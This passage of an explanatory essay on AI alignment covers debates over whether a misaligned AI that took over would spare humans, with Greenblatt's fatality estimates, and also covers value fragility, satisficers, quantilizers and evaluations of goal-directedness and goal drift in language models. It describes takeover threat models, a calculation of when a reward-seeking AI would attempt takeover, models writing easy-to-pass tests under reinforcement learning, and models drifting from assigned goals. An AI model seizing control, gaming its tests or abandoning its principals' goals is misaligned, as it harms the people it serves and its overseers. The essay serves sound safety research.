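Soares also argued that a goal might not get even a trillionth of the resources if the same resources could produce something slightly better. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but if the same $5 could do so in a way that also taught them the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. The fish would then get his idea of a good life rather than their own. As in the glass problem, an AI with a slight interest in humans might get more of what it wants from creatures it has designed to replace them.

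Christiano thought this made ordinary kindness sound stranger than it is, since most people who wanted to help some creatures would try something else if the creatures hated the proposed help. He imagined a weaker species discussing whether the humans approaching them would murder them all. One member hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, and another expects the humans to impose changes as bad as death. He thought the second was wrong about humans, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually also show some respect for their autonomy. Another participant asked whether the worst case was simply leaving the creatures alone, since anyone worried about ruining the creatures' lives could choose not to give them new powers.

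Soares said the exchange had moved him toward thinking that an AI might keep people alive but warp them, although he mentioned a threshold of only about 1 in 1,000. He was not sure he would put his confidence that humans would die above 90%.

The kind of care most likely to save people would be a reluctance to interfere with creatures that already exist. The easiest way to satisfy it is to leave them alone, so an AI would have no reason to replace them with a substitute. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that AIs trained on human culture might well acquire this preference. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would avoid harming any that did.

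Other participants doubted that a preference for existing creatures would survive reflection. One wished chickens well and would have spent a large share of his resources to end factory farming, but he would not have minded a future without chickens. Another expected that, on reflection, he would not favor minds that happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones that could exist instead. A third replied that an AI with any kindness would avoid a process of reflection that led to a result it found horrifying. The counterargument was that each step might seem fine to the AI while the result horrified everyone else.

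Another objection was that an AI could also put small weights on bad things. If a trillionth of its preferences could favour protecting the weak, another trillionth could favour watching enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflicted with what they wanted. He disputed only the claim that an AI would be too indifferent to people to do anything but use them for their atoms.

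### What "95 percent nice" leaves out

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in 2025, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They warn against expecting an AI that acts nice 95% of the time to give humanity a respectable share of the future. That inference treats alignment as a single scale on which an AI can be 95% of the way along, but the remaining 5% might not just make a good outcome slightly worse.

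The central distinction is between a value that designers have only partly loaded into an AI and one they have fully loaded but given a low weight. In the diamond example, the capped agent fully values diamond, with a weight of 1%, and once it has enough staples, it devotes half of everything to diamonds. An agent that values glitter values only part of what makes something a diamond. With more resources it would make more glass, and raising the weight from 1% to 90% would not produce a single diamond.

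They apply this to an AI that has picked up something like curiosity and an interest in conservation. Observers might say it was developing humane drives. After becoming superintelligent, it might pursue its strange curiosity without any consciousness, and preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to its taste. Similarly, people who care about nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children. One preference can distort another in this way, even when both sound harmless.

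They also suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI really does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might then:

- grant any wish, so that humanity ends the first time someone wishes for that
- build a small world that satisfies people's spite and vengeance as well as their love
- hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years
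- count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals
- move everyone into a computer simulation, where the first people to master it rule forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these are examples, not predictions. The examples show that many kinds of slight care would be bad for people, but not how probable each kind is. One could easily list a dozen ways a friend's help could go wrong, yet friends usually do help. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people share a huge set of values with their friends without noticing, and that an AI may lack many of them. Christiano would say that an AI trained on human writing and rewarded for treating people well has some of these values too. Neither side can test an AI with the power to do as it likes, so each side's estimate depends largely on how similar to people it expects AIs to be.

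### How fragile human values are

The most extreme example of a partly loaded value, which goes back to a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky, is an AI that has every human value except a preference for novelty. It finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could load everything except novelty could almost certainly stop the AI before it went that far. The example illustrates what researchers call the fragility of value. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?* summarises the 2009 argument as the claim that a future without reliable inheritance from human values will contain almost nothing of worth.

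Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility as a relation between two agents. If their values differ slightly after each has reflected, and one optimizes the future very intensely, the result will be poor by the other's standards. If fragility holds in both directions, a future run by humans would also be poor by the standards of an AI whose values differ slightly from theirs, which could give even a nearly aligned AI a reason to want control.

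A small calculation shows that much depends on how the values differ. Suppose a good future needs both happiness, h, and novelty, n, where h + n = 1, and its value to people is √(h × n). The best result is an even split, with a value of 0.5. AIs with different utility functions would produce these results:

| AI's utility function | Happiness | Novelty | Value to people, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
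| 0.6 ln(h) + 0.4 ln(n) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 0.99 ln(h) + 0.01 ln(n) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 20% |
| h only | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6h + 0.4n | 1 | 0 | 0% |

An AI with moderately wrong weights does almost no harm if it needs some of each good, as people do. Even a 1% weight on novelty preserves a fifth of the value. Leaving novelty out ruins the outcome, just as omitting quality control ruined the diamond factory. The last AI includes every good and has the same weights as the first, but it still destroys everything because it treats happiness and novelty as interchangeable. Whether two sets of values are "slightly different" therefore depends on more than how similar they look when written down.

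The calculation also assumes that a single agent controls everything and maximizes its utility. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, raises a question separate from fragility. A motive that would ruin a universe under such an agent might do little harm in an AI that works on limited tasks and lets people correct it, just as someone with odd tastes can be a safe pharmacist.

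### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gives numerical estimates that bear on the dispute over survival. Assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over, he guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but the notes show which assumptions matter most.

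He uses "death" more broadly than usual. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them into something extremely different without their informed consent, or uploads their minds to a computer in a way they would reject on reflection. Some of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would therefore count as deaths in his estimates.

Like Christiano, he thinks that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources. Keeping them physically alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which he estimates would lose it well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Keeping them only as uploads might take a trillionth. A slight motivation might therefore save people but not much else. For example, the AI could boil the oceans while keeping everyone in a shelter.

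He puts the chance that an AI would have some small motivation to keep people alive at about 85%, either because it cares or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward it for doing so. But he gives a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Together, these leave about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that it exists and suffices. He sees three main ways it could fail:

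- The AI is impatient, so a short delay costs it a lot. An AI that valued each year 5% less than the one before would lose about 0.4% of its total from a month's delay, which is over four million times a billionth.
- Several AIs are racing one another, and any that paused to spare people would lose a substantial share to the rest.
- The AI never gets around to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities, and an AI might be too.

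He also gives a 30% chance that the AI would have a much larger motivation (more than one part in a thousand), which would usually overcome these problems. After adjusting for this, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill or transform people, and about 5% for the takeover itself, because killing people might be the easiest way to win. A small motivation would do little to prevent deaths from these last two causes.

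A reader who agreed with much of the reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at 10–15%, rather than Greenblatt's 85%. Using 12% in Greenblatt's calculation lowers the chance that a small motivation exists and suffices from about 70% to about 10%. The reader thought that an AI would care about people in a way that stayed good for them only if its designers had done very well, and that such designers would probably have prevented the takeover. A failed attempt, in the reader's view, would more likely produce crude simulated humans saying "amazing work" around the clock. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the question behind Soares's objection, which is whether an accidental interest in people would be an interest in the right thing.

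### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

An AI with a capped goal stops competing for resources once it has enough, and some AI safety researchers propose using this before any takeover. If an AI has picked up an unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy, developers could satisfy it as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. The researchers compare this to hunger, since most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, and a stable society makes sure they can eat without stealing.

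For example, a trained AI might want only high reward on each task. Developers could promise it nearly the full reward whatever the quality of its work, plus a small bonus for doing well. Suppose the AI's utility from reward is capped at 1, the guaranteed reward gives it 0.99, and it is 90% confident that the developers will keep their promise. Cooperation is then worth about 0.89 to it, so it would attempt a takeover only if it thought the chance of success was above 89%. An AI with an uncapped goal that valued success 1,000 times as much as the promised reward would make the attempt at a chance of about 0.1%.

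The developers would find out what an AI wants by offering it choices during real tasks, including gambles between different rewards, and observing what it picks. They would have to keep their promises, because an AI that expects them to cheat has no reason to choose honestly. In one trial, a version of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to a charity, plus $5 if it succeeded at the task.

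Satisfying one preference can also give a worse one more influence over an AI's choices. Suppose an AI's unintended goals are 90% a wish for reward and 10% a wish for lasting power. Once it has its reward, the wish for power would drive nearly all its choices, although it could still lose the reward if caught. Similarly, the capped agent spent half its resources on diamonds once it had enough staples, though in that case the designers wanted the diamonds, which had the small weight. An AI might also work less hard once it has most of what it wants. And since a sufficiently powerful AI could be almost certain of success, the method would at best help before AIs become that powerful.

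### Surviving and flourishing

The reader who disagreed with Greenblatt gave an example of an AI that would spare everyone and give them almost nothing. This AI loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills. It gains 10 units for each star it lets people use and 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would lose 8 billion units by killing all eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. But if it could either use a star or give it to humanity, it would always use it. People would live, perhaps comfortably, but have no part in what happened to the rest of the universe.

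Whether this would be a success depends on whether one is asking about human survival or about what future humanity gets. Christiano and Greenblatt mostly estimate how many people would be alive after a takeover, though both also consider it a serious loss if humanity no longer decides its own future. Soares said he had not thought much about whether humanity might get a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, because it mattered little compared with what people could do with the whole reachable universe. Yudkowsky and Soares write that confining humanity to a terrarium would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people inside were happy.

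One participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. A warning of near-certain death would therefore mislead them if survival is fairly likely, even if the loss of the galaxies were certain. Soares replied that he did expect death, and that people who claim to care mainly about their own circle might change their minds on reflection. The objection still seems right about how to state the risk. Predicting that everyone will die is different from predicting that humanity will lose nearly everything it could have had, and evidence that an AI would care slightly about humans bears mainly on the first prediction.

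The philosopher William MacAskill explicitly separates the two questions. He reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025 and found its arguments disappointing. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", giving 1% to 40% as an example. He did not see how anyone could be confident that all the work people might do on alignment, including work done with AI help, would be insufficient. But he expects humanity to do badly with the future even if alignment goes well.

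MacAskill treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving, S, multiplied by how good the future is if we do, F, where 1 is the best it could be. He argues that F is 0.1 or less. If S is 0.8, as in an example he uses, the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.1, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8. In general, the two possible gains are

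from certain survival: F × (1 − S)

from the best possible future: S × (1 − F)

The second gain is larger whenever S is greater than F. If F is 0.1, this holds as long as the risk of not surviving is below 90%. These are the largest possible gains, and no one knows how to achieve them. MacAskill says it is still unclear how much people can improve F.

MacAskill uses "not surviving" to mean locking in any future of nearly zero value, including extinction. If an AI kept everyone alive in comfort on a billionth of the universe's resources, Greenblatt would count no deaths, but MacAskill could count that future as a failure to survive.

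## Whether a maximizer is worth aiming for

Turner thinks designers should not try to build a maximizer, even of diamonds, and he isn't sure what a perfect maximizer of human values would be. An AI that maximizes the good may still seem desirable because, by MacAskill's figures, most of the possible gain comes from making the future as good as it could be.

### Turner's case against the problem

In his reply to Soares, Turner wrote that an agent that decides, on reflection, to optimize one familiar quantity is "anti-natural" and probably extremely hard to get. In his training story, the tasks that teach the AI to seek diamonds also teach it to want power and enjoy games. To get a pure maximizer, the designers would have to stop those interests from forming or remove them all later, although some of them help the AI learn. An AI can keep these interests and still make plenty of diamond. Researchers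 who fail to build a maximizer may therefore have learned only that single-mindedness is hard to produce, which matters little if nobody needs a single-minded AI.

Turner also objects to assuming unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, the obvious design is to score every possible plan and carry out the highest-scoring one. This fully exposes the AI to the optimizer's curse, and Turner considers the design basically impossible to align. He calls the assumption a subtle but serious trap because it leads researchers to work on that design.

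He has sketched a planner that starts with a plan to do nothing, considers five changes to it, and adopts the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until none of the five changes helps. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options for each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, but this planner would consider at most 250 in 50 rounds. It could still drift toward plans it overrates, since each round keeps a change that looks good, but it never searches all possible plans for the one it overrates most.

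Arbital's argument for assuming unlimited computing power was that people who can't solve a problem with unlimited power can't solve it with less. Turner's objection is consistent with that claim, because anyone who could build his planner could also run it on an unlimited computer. He objects that the assumption draws researchers' attention away from some safeguards. Declining to think through certain plans, for example, looks like a defect in an ideal agent that can think through everything, so researchers who start from that ideal may never consider it.

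### Limited tasks

An engineer on LessWrong asked why anyone would give an AI a lofty goal like maximizing diamonds. A company could instead ask it to plan the layout of a synthesis plant, order the equipment, compare each day's construction with the plans and, once the plant was running, empty and clean one machine. Other software would block any task unlike those the AI had already shown it could do. Fences and timers would limit the damage from accidents, which happen with all industrial equipment.

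Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, replied that a sane developer would indeed proceed this way. The developer would divide the work into as many concrete, checkable tasks as possible and use the weakest AI that could do each one, and nobody would build an open-ended maximizer. He added that a shortage of time, and parts of the work that nobody understood at the outset, would limit how finely the developer could divide it. The comment appears in *All of Rob Bensinger's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong. Bensinger notes that his comments reflect his own views and not necessarily his employer's, although in this one he describes what MIRI imagines.

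Bensinger says the reason to solve the diamond problem is to become less confused about how goal-directed thinking works. He compared it to Yudkowsky's essay *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which imagines people who want to reach the Moon but have not worked out how to fire a cannonball into orbit around an airless Earth. They don't need a cannonball in orbit, but not knowing how to put one there shows that they don't yet understand orbits. Bensinger thinks that with a similar understanding of goals, developers might build powerful AI from parts whose behaviour they could predict, test and limit.

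Bensinger argues that limited tasks aren't enough by themselves, because a developer who uses only weak AI doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He thinks someone will have to end that danger, and he knows of no way for AI to help that doesn't require a dangerously powerful system. He usually imagines using such a system to develop whole-brain emulation, which would run detailed copies of human minds on computers, and letting the emulated people work out how to align more advanced AI.

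Other participants were not persuaded. One said that using AI to end the danger amounted to a superintelligent weapon and a global coup. Another compared it to responding to the risk of dangerous virus research by releasing a virus whose symptoms include less interest in virus research. This participant approved of the limited tasks but called them tool-building, which doesn't involve giving an AI any values.

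In a different discussion, Bensinger himself doubted that an AI could be limited enough to be safe and still capable enough to help greatly with alignment research. Its developers would struggle to tell whether it was being honest or whether its answers were right. This doubt does not apply to the engineer's plan for diamonds, because anyone can weigh and test the stones, and a plant divides naturally into small jobs. But limited AI looks much less promising for emulating a brain or solving alignment, where nobody can check the result as easily.

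Dividing up a task also leaves open how to train an AI to do the parts. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one method in *MONA* (2025). In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the first step for the eventual result, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. The researchers avoided this by rewarding each step only for how useful an overseer expected it to be. An AI trained this way can't learn a good strategy whose early steps look useless to the overseer, so this method too can produce less than the maximum.

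### Whether the insight requires solving the problem

In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all*, Soares complains that people respond to the diamond problem by proposing training that might, for all they know, make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He wants to know how to build a mind that cleanly pursues a particular objective, rather than "a pile of kludges that careens around at the whims of reflection and happenstance."

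Soares also sees sources of that knowledge besides the diamond problem. When Bensinger asked him which alignment results would impress him, one of his answers was a specific and comprehensive understanding of AI models. Researchers could demonstrate it by precisely predicting the abilities and quirks of the next generation of models before running them. Such a result would be about real networks and would not require an unlimited computer or a maximizer.

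Turner thinks that progress may not require this much understanding. Someone who recommends deep learning for recognizing images can't explain how the resulting network will work inside, but the advice is still good. Similarly, a training method that plausibly leads to an AI that makes lots of real diamonds would be progress even if its inventors couldn't explain the AI. The comparison is fair as far as usefulness goes, but developers can test a vision network on new images, and its mistakes rarely prevent them from trying again. If an AI's goals change only after it has reflected or gained power, earlier tests may not reveal the change, and the developers may have no second attempt.

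As a compromise, one commenter suggested training a million AIs, each with different rewards, and studying how close each came to valuing diamonds. Researchers would do the same with bananas and chairs, and would try deleting some shards or freezing some while training others. Success with several targets would bear directly on Soares's question, which is about aiming at targets in general. The main weakness, which the commenter also identified, is that the AIs that seemed best might only be better liars, so the experiments depend on reliable ways to read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

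Researchers could probably get much of the insight, then, without solving the problem as Yudkowsky posed it. MIRI's choices suggest that it no longer expects theoretical work to succeed in time. Bensinger writes that its leaders lost so much hope in agent foundations, the field that includes the diamond problem, that they stopped wanting to support it themselves, though he thinks it is good on balance that the field exists. MIRI now mainly aims to make a halt in AI development more likely and to improve public understanding of the danger.

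The insight could also be dangerous, because if a program has a slot for any utility function, someone can fill it with paperclips as easily as diamonds. One LessWrong commenter argued that better aim makes both paradise and annihilation more likely, and that only choosing better goals changes the balance between them. Another suggested that an AI nobody can aim would wander from goal to goal and never take over the world. Others replied that such an AI could still settle on a goal of its own and pursue it effectively. Soares warned of a related risk, that a comprehensive understanding of AI models might help make them more capable before it helps align them.

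### A small target with large effects

Designers who don't need the most diamond possible might ask for a fixed amount. Nick Bostrom examined this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), using paperclips. An AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, even though a small factory could finish the job in a few weeks, which makes the goal sound safe. The AI may have miscounted, its sensors may be faulty, or some of the paperclips may not meet the definition.

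Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if it makes exactly one million paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then its probability of success, which every inspection raises a little. If each inspection cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth, the AI is 99.9% sure after three. A fourth adds 0.09 percentage points, a fifth adds 0.009, and the gains never reach zero. Because the AI values nothing else, it would use the world's resources for more cameras, more computers to check its reasoning, and defences against anyone who might steal a paperclip. Accepting any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 would make success easier, but the AI could still make itself slightly more certain.

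The target is small, but the AI is still a maximizer, and what it maximizes is the probability of having hit the target. One remedy is to charge it for what it uses:

U = P(success) − λR

Here R is the number of inspections and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each. If λ is one in a million, the AI stops after the sixth inspection, because a seventh would raise the probability of success by only 0.9 in a million. The penalty works if R includes every effect the designers care about. If R covers electricity but not water, the AI has a reason to choose methods that use a lot of water, so the penalty is itself an incomplete proxy for what the designers care about.

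### Satisficers

A satisficer can have the same goal as a maximizer but uses a different rule for choosing plans. It might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of making a million paperclips, or any plan that yields at least 100 tonnes of diamond in expectation.

In a LessWrong post from 2011 titled *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong, who later proved the theorem about irrational agents with Mindermann, pointed out that one acceptable plan is to turn into a maximizer. Let r be the level the satisficer requires. Suppose some plan reaches r, and the satisficer could rewrite itself as a maximizer of the same quantity at little cost. The maximizer would find that plan or a better one, so

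E[U | become a maximizer] ≥ E[U | best plan the satisficer could find] ≥ r

Rewriting itself as a maximizer therefore passes the satisficer's test. It may also be among the easiest acceptable plans to find, because the satisficer only has to expect that a maximizer would make 100 tonnes of diamond, without working out how. On the unfamiliar planet, where the limit is a million tonnes, a satisficer with a target of 100 tonnes could end up using everything within its reach.

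The title overstates the conclusion a little. A satisficer doesn't prefer becoming a maximizer to any other plan that reaches r, so whether it becomes one depends on the order in which it considers plans. Armstrong made a similar point in 2015, when he wrote that the real problem is that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. Designers might add an upper limit, so that the AI accepts only plans expected to yield between 100 and 110 tonnes. That would rule out releasing a diamond maximizer on the planet, but not building a second AI with the goal of making exactly 105 tonnes, which would behave like the one with the paperclips.

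*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources. The proposal relies on those preferences already being limited. As in Bostrom's example, an AI that wants a fixed reward may also want to be as sure as possible of getting it, so promising the reward helps only if relying on the developers is at least as likely to secure it as seizing control.

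### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule in *Quantilizers* (2015) that limits how hard an AI optimizes. It requires a trusted distribution, written γ (gamma), which gives the probability of each action that some acceptable agent might take, such as a careful human engineer. A quantilizer then works as follows:

1. It ranks the possible actions by how much utility it expects from each.
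2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution's probability.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

With q = 1, the AI simply imitates the engineer. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the engineer might take. In between, an action a that the AI keeps has probability γ(a)/q, and every other action has probability zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the AI keeps only part of its probability.)

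Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any quantity that is never negative. The designers don't need to know what it is. Since no action's probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q,

E[h | quantilizer] = Σ h(a)γ(a)/q ≤ (1/q) × E[h | trusted distribution]

where the sum runs over the actions that the AI keeps. With q = 0.01, its expected harm is at most 100 times the engineer's. Taylor also proved that no other rule does better by its own estimate of utility while guaranteeing this bound for every possible kind of harm. Such a rule may not give any action more than 1/q times its trusted probability, so the best it can do is give the top actions as much as they are allowed and stop when the probabilities add up to 1. That is what a quantilizer does.

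Suppose an engineer on the planet described earlier has three possible plans. An ordinary plant would make 100 tonnes of diamond, an excellent one would make 1,000, and the third plan would make 1,000,000 but destroy everything on the planet.

| Rule | Ordinary plant | Excellent plant | Destructive plan | Expected diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 98.9999% | 1% | 0.0001% | 110 t |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 1,100 t |
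| Quantilizer, q = 0.0001 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 10,990 t |
| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1,000,000 t |

With q = 0.01, the AI makes ten times as much diamond as the engineer and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying everything. With the smaller q, that chance is 1 in 100, and most of the expected diamond comes from the destructive plan. A quantilizer might also turn itself into a maximizer, but unlike the satisficer, it can do so at most 1/q times as often as the engineer would.

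The same inequality limits the benefits. A quantilizer's expected output of diamond is at most 1/q times the engineer's, so its attainment ratio can be close to 1 only where the engineer's ratio is at least about q. In the example, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a ratio of 0.0011. A quantilizer can produce much more of a target than people do, but it can't robustly maximize the target in conditions where people would produce only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

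### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound limits risk only relative to the trusted distribution. If the engineer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the bound for q = 0.01 allows the AI a 1 in 10 chance. The bound also holds only if an action does the same harm whoever takes it. One engineer who buys up a town's carbon supply may do no damage, but a thousand quantilizers that all favour that plan could cause a shortage.

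Repeated choices can weaken the bound much further. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual steps in a row, and the engineer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking each, or one in a million of taking both. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately could take each with probability 1/10, and both with probability 1/100, which is 10,000 times the engineer's chance. After ten such steps the factor could in principle reach 100¹⁰, which would make the guarantee worthless. The factor stays at 100 if the AI instead makes one choice among complete ten-step plans, but then it has to commit in advance to the whole plan or to a rule for responding to whatever happens.

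Designers also don't have the trusted distribution itself. They would have to train a network to imitate careful engineers, and the bound would then apply to the imitation. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and colleagues argued that this matters a great deal for the related method of penalizing an AI for departing from a model of trusted behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor is uncertain what a person would do, so it assigns some probability to many actions that no person would take. An AI penalized for departing from the predictor can choose among those actions while incurring little penalty, and the same actions could fill the top 1% from which a quantilizer chooses.

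Recent research on language models has come close to testing quantilizers without using the name. In best-of-n sampling, an answer can be selected only if it is one of the n draws, so its probability is at most n times its original probability, and the harm bound holds with n in place of 1/q. Gao and colleagues' falling gold scores are consistent with that bound, which limits how much worse things can get but doesn't guarantee any improvement.

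Huang, Block and colleagues proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that best-of-n can get worse as n grows when the scores are imperfect. They proposed an alternative that raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and penalizes large departures from the original model. They showed that its guaranteed performance does not decline as the program draws more answers. The result assumes that the scores are accurate on average for answers the original model would give, which is a weaker assumption than accuracy on every possible answer.

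The limit on gain that Aouad and colleagues proved in 2026 can also help in choosing q. Keeping the top fraction q moves the distribution by a KL divergence of log(1/q), and the limit stops rising once the divergence exceeds log(1 + 2pM). With 5,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 5,000), this happens at a q of about 1 in 10,000. In their model, reducing q further would raise the limit on harm but not the limit on gain.

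## Whether current AI systems maximize anything

Designers might choose a quantilizer because they fear a maximizer, but it is doubtful that anyone has built a maximizer yet. In a LessWrong discussion of the diamond problem, one commenter did not know of "even a single demonstration" of a real-world system that robustly maximizes a fixed utility function, whether or not anyone chose that function, and saw no particular reason to believe that such a system was practical. Another participant thought that people generally expect training to give an AI some definite goal, and mostly worry that it will be the wrong one.

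The claim concerns systems that act in the world. A route planner can find the shortest path on any map it receives, and in that sense it maximizes a fixed function across those maps. But if a flood closes a road that the map shows as open, it will keep recommending that road. The commenter had in mind a system that notices when its strategy is failing, corrects it, and still pursues the same goal in an environment very different from the one it learned in.

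To refute the claim, researchers would have to name a quantity in the world beforehand, put a system into conditions unlike its training, and show that it produces nearly the maximum in all of them. They would need to know the maximum, so they would probably have to do this in a small simulated world, and people could dispute whether the result counted.

Most tests of language models look for cases where a model achieves less of a particular goal than it could have. Such a shortfall rules out only the goal tested. An AI that could easily have earned more profit is not maximizing profit, but it might still be consistently pursuing something else, such as its users' approval. These tests therefore can't show that a model has no fixed goal.

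### Using abilities toward a stated goal

An AI may fall short of the maximum because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the unused ability. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result they would expect if the model made full use of its abilities. A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does its best scores 1, even if its best is poor.

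One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks in a simulated world described in text. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one any number of times, but the readings were noisy. A single reading of an 8 cm block was typically off by about 0.8 cm, whereas the average of 16 readings would be off by about 0.2 cm. Suppose that two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, and that a model would get 17 cm if it measured carefully but actually gets 16 cm. Its GD is then 0.5. If the tallest possible tower averages 17.5 cm, its attainment ratio is 0.91, which is much higher because even a random choice gets most of the height.

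To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues gave each model the parts of the task separately. For example, they recorded how accurately it measured a block when that was all it had to do, then simulated the whole task 10,000 times with errors of that size. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. In other tasks, the models had to arrange the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and distracting passages from Wikipedia.

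Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built its towers without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed well below its estimated ability.

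The models may have had a stable goal despite the missing effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block 16 times. If so, the models resemble the mixed-goal agent, for which diamond is one goal among several. The models also ranked fairly similarly across tasks, so the score seems to reflect something about each model and not just about one task.

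A high score would not have shown that a model was a maximizer either. Several models scored about 1 on arranging blocks whose heights they already knew, which means only that they did as well as their performance on the separate parts predicted. If a model also does not use its full ability on the parts, the researchers will underestimate that ability and its GD will be too high. All eight models are now old. Everitt and colleagues could not test reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, because those models often made up the simulated world's replies.

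### Keeping a goal under pressure

A robust maximizer would also have to keep its goal during long tasks, even when other people wanted something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with four 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never directly told it to switch.

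Arike and colleagues measured drift as the drop, under pressure, in the share of its budget that a model put into stocks that fit its goal. A model that invested 80% of its budget in low-emission companies when left alone and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from profit. When the models were told that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal", they drifted very little.

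The most effective messages appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest. An email might argue, for instance, that higher profits would help pension funds. A model swayed by such an email is not robustly maximizing low emissions, but it may be consistently trying to help the people it hears from. The sharp effect of a more forceful instruction fits this explanation, since a helpful assistant would take into account how firmly its employer held the goal.

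A different experiment is harder to explain in this way. The models received the forceful version of the instructions. Their goal was to minimize emissions, but they first had to make profits until the fund was large enough and then return to that goal. In all 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the wrong ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds.

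The models may have been copying their own earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making rounds with meaningless text of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

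More recent models seem steadier. *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026) reports that most state-of-the-art models generally resisted pressure when told to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could see its record, they often continued its behaviour.

Agents at work commonly inherit someone else's mistakes, and a robust profit maximizer would have sold the bad investments. However, a new employee might reasonably take the record as a sign that the fund's policy had changed. If the model did the same, it misinterpreted its instructions, which is still a failure to maximize profit but not necessarily a change of goal.

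A model with no drift might still be far from maximizing. Arike and colleagues score drift by comparing each model with its own behaviour when nobody is pressuring it, so an agent that always put 60% of its budget into the right stocks would score zero, the same as one that always put in 100%.

### Runaway quantities

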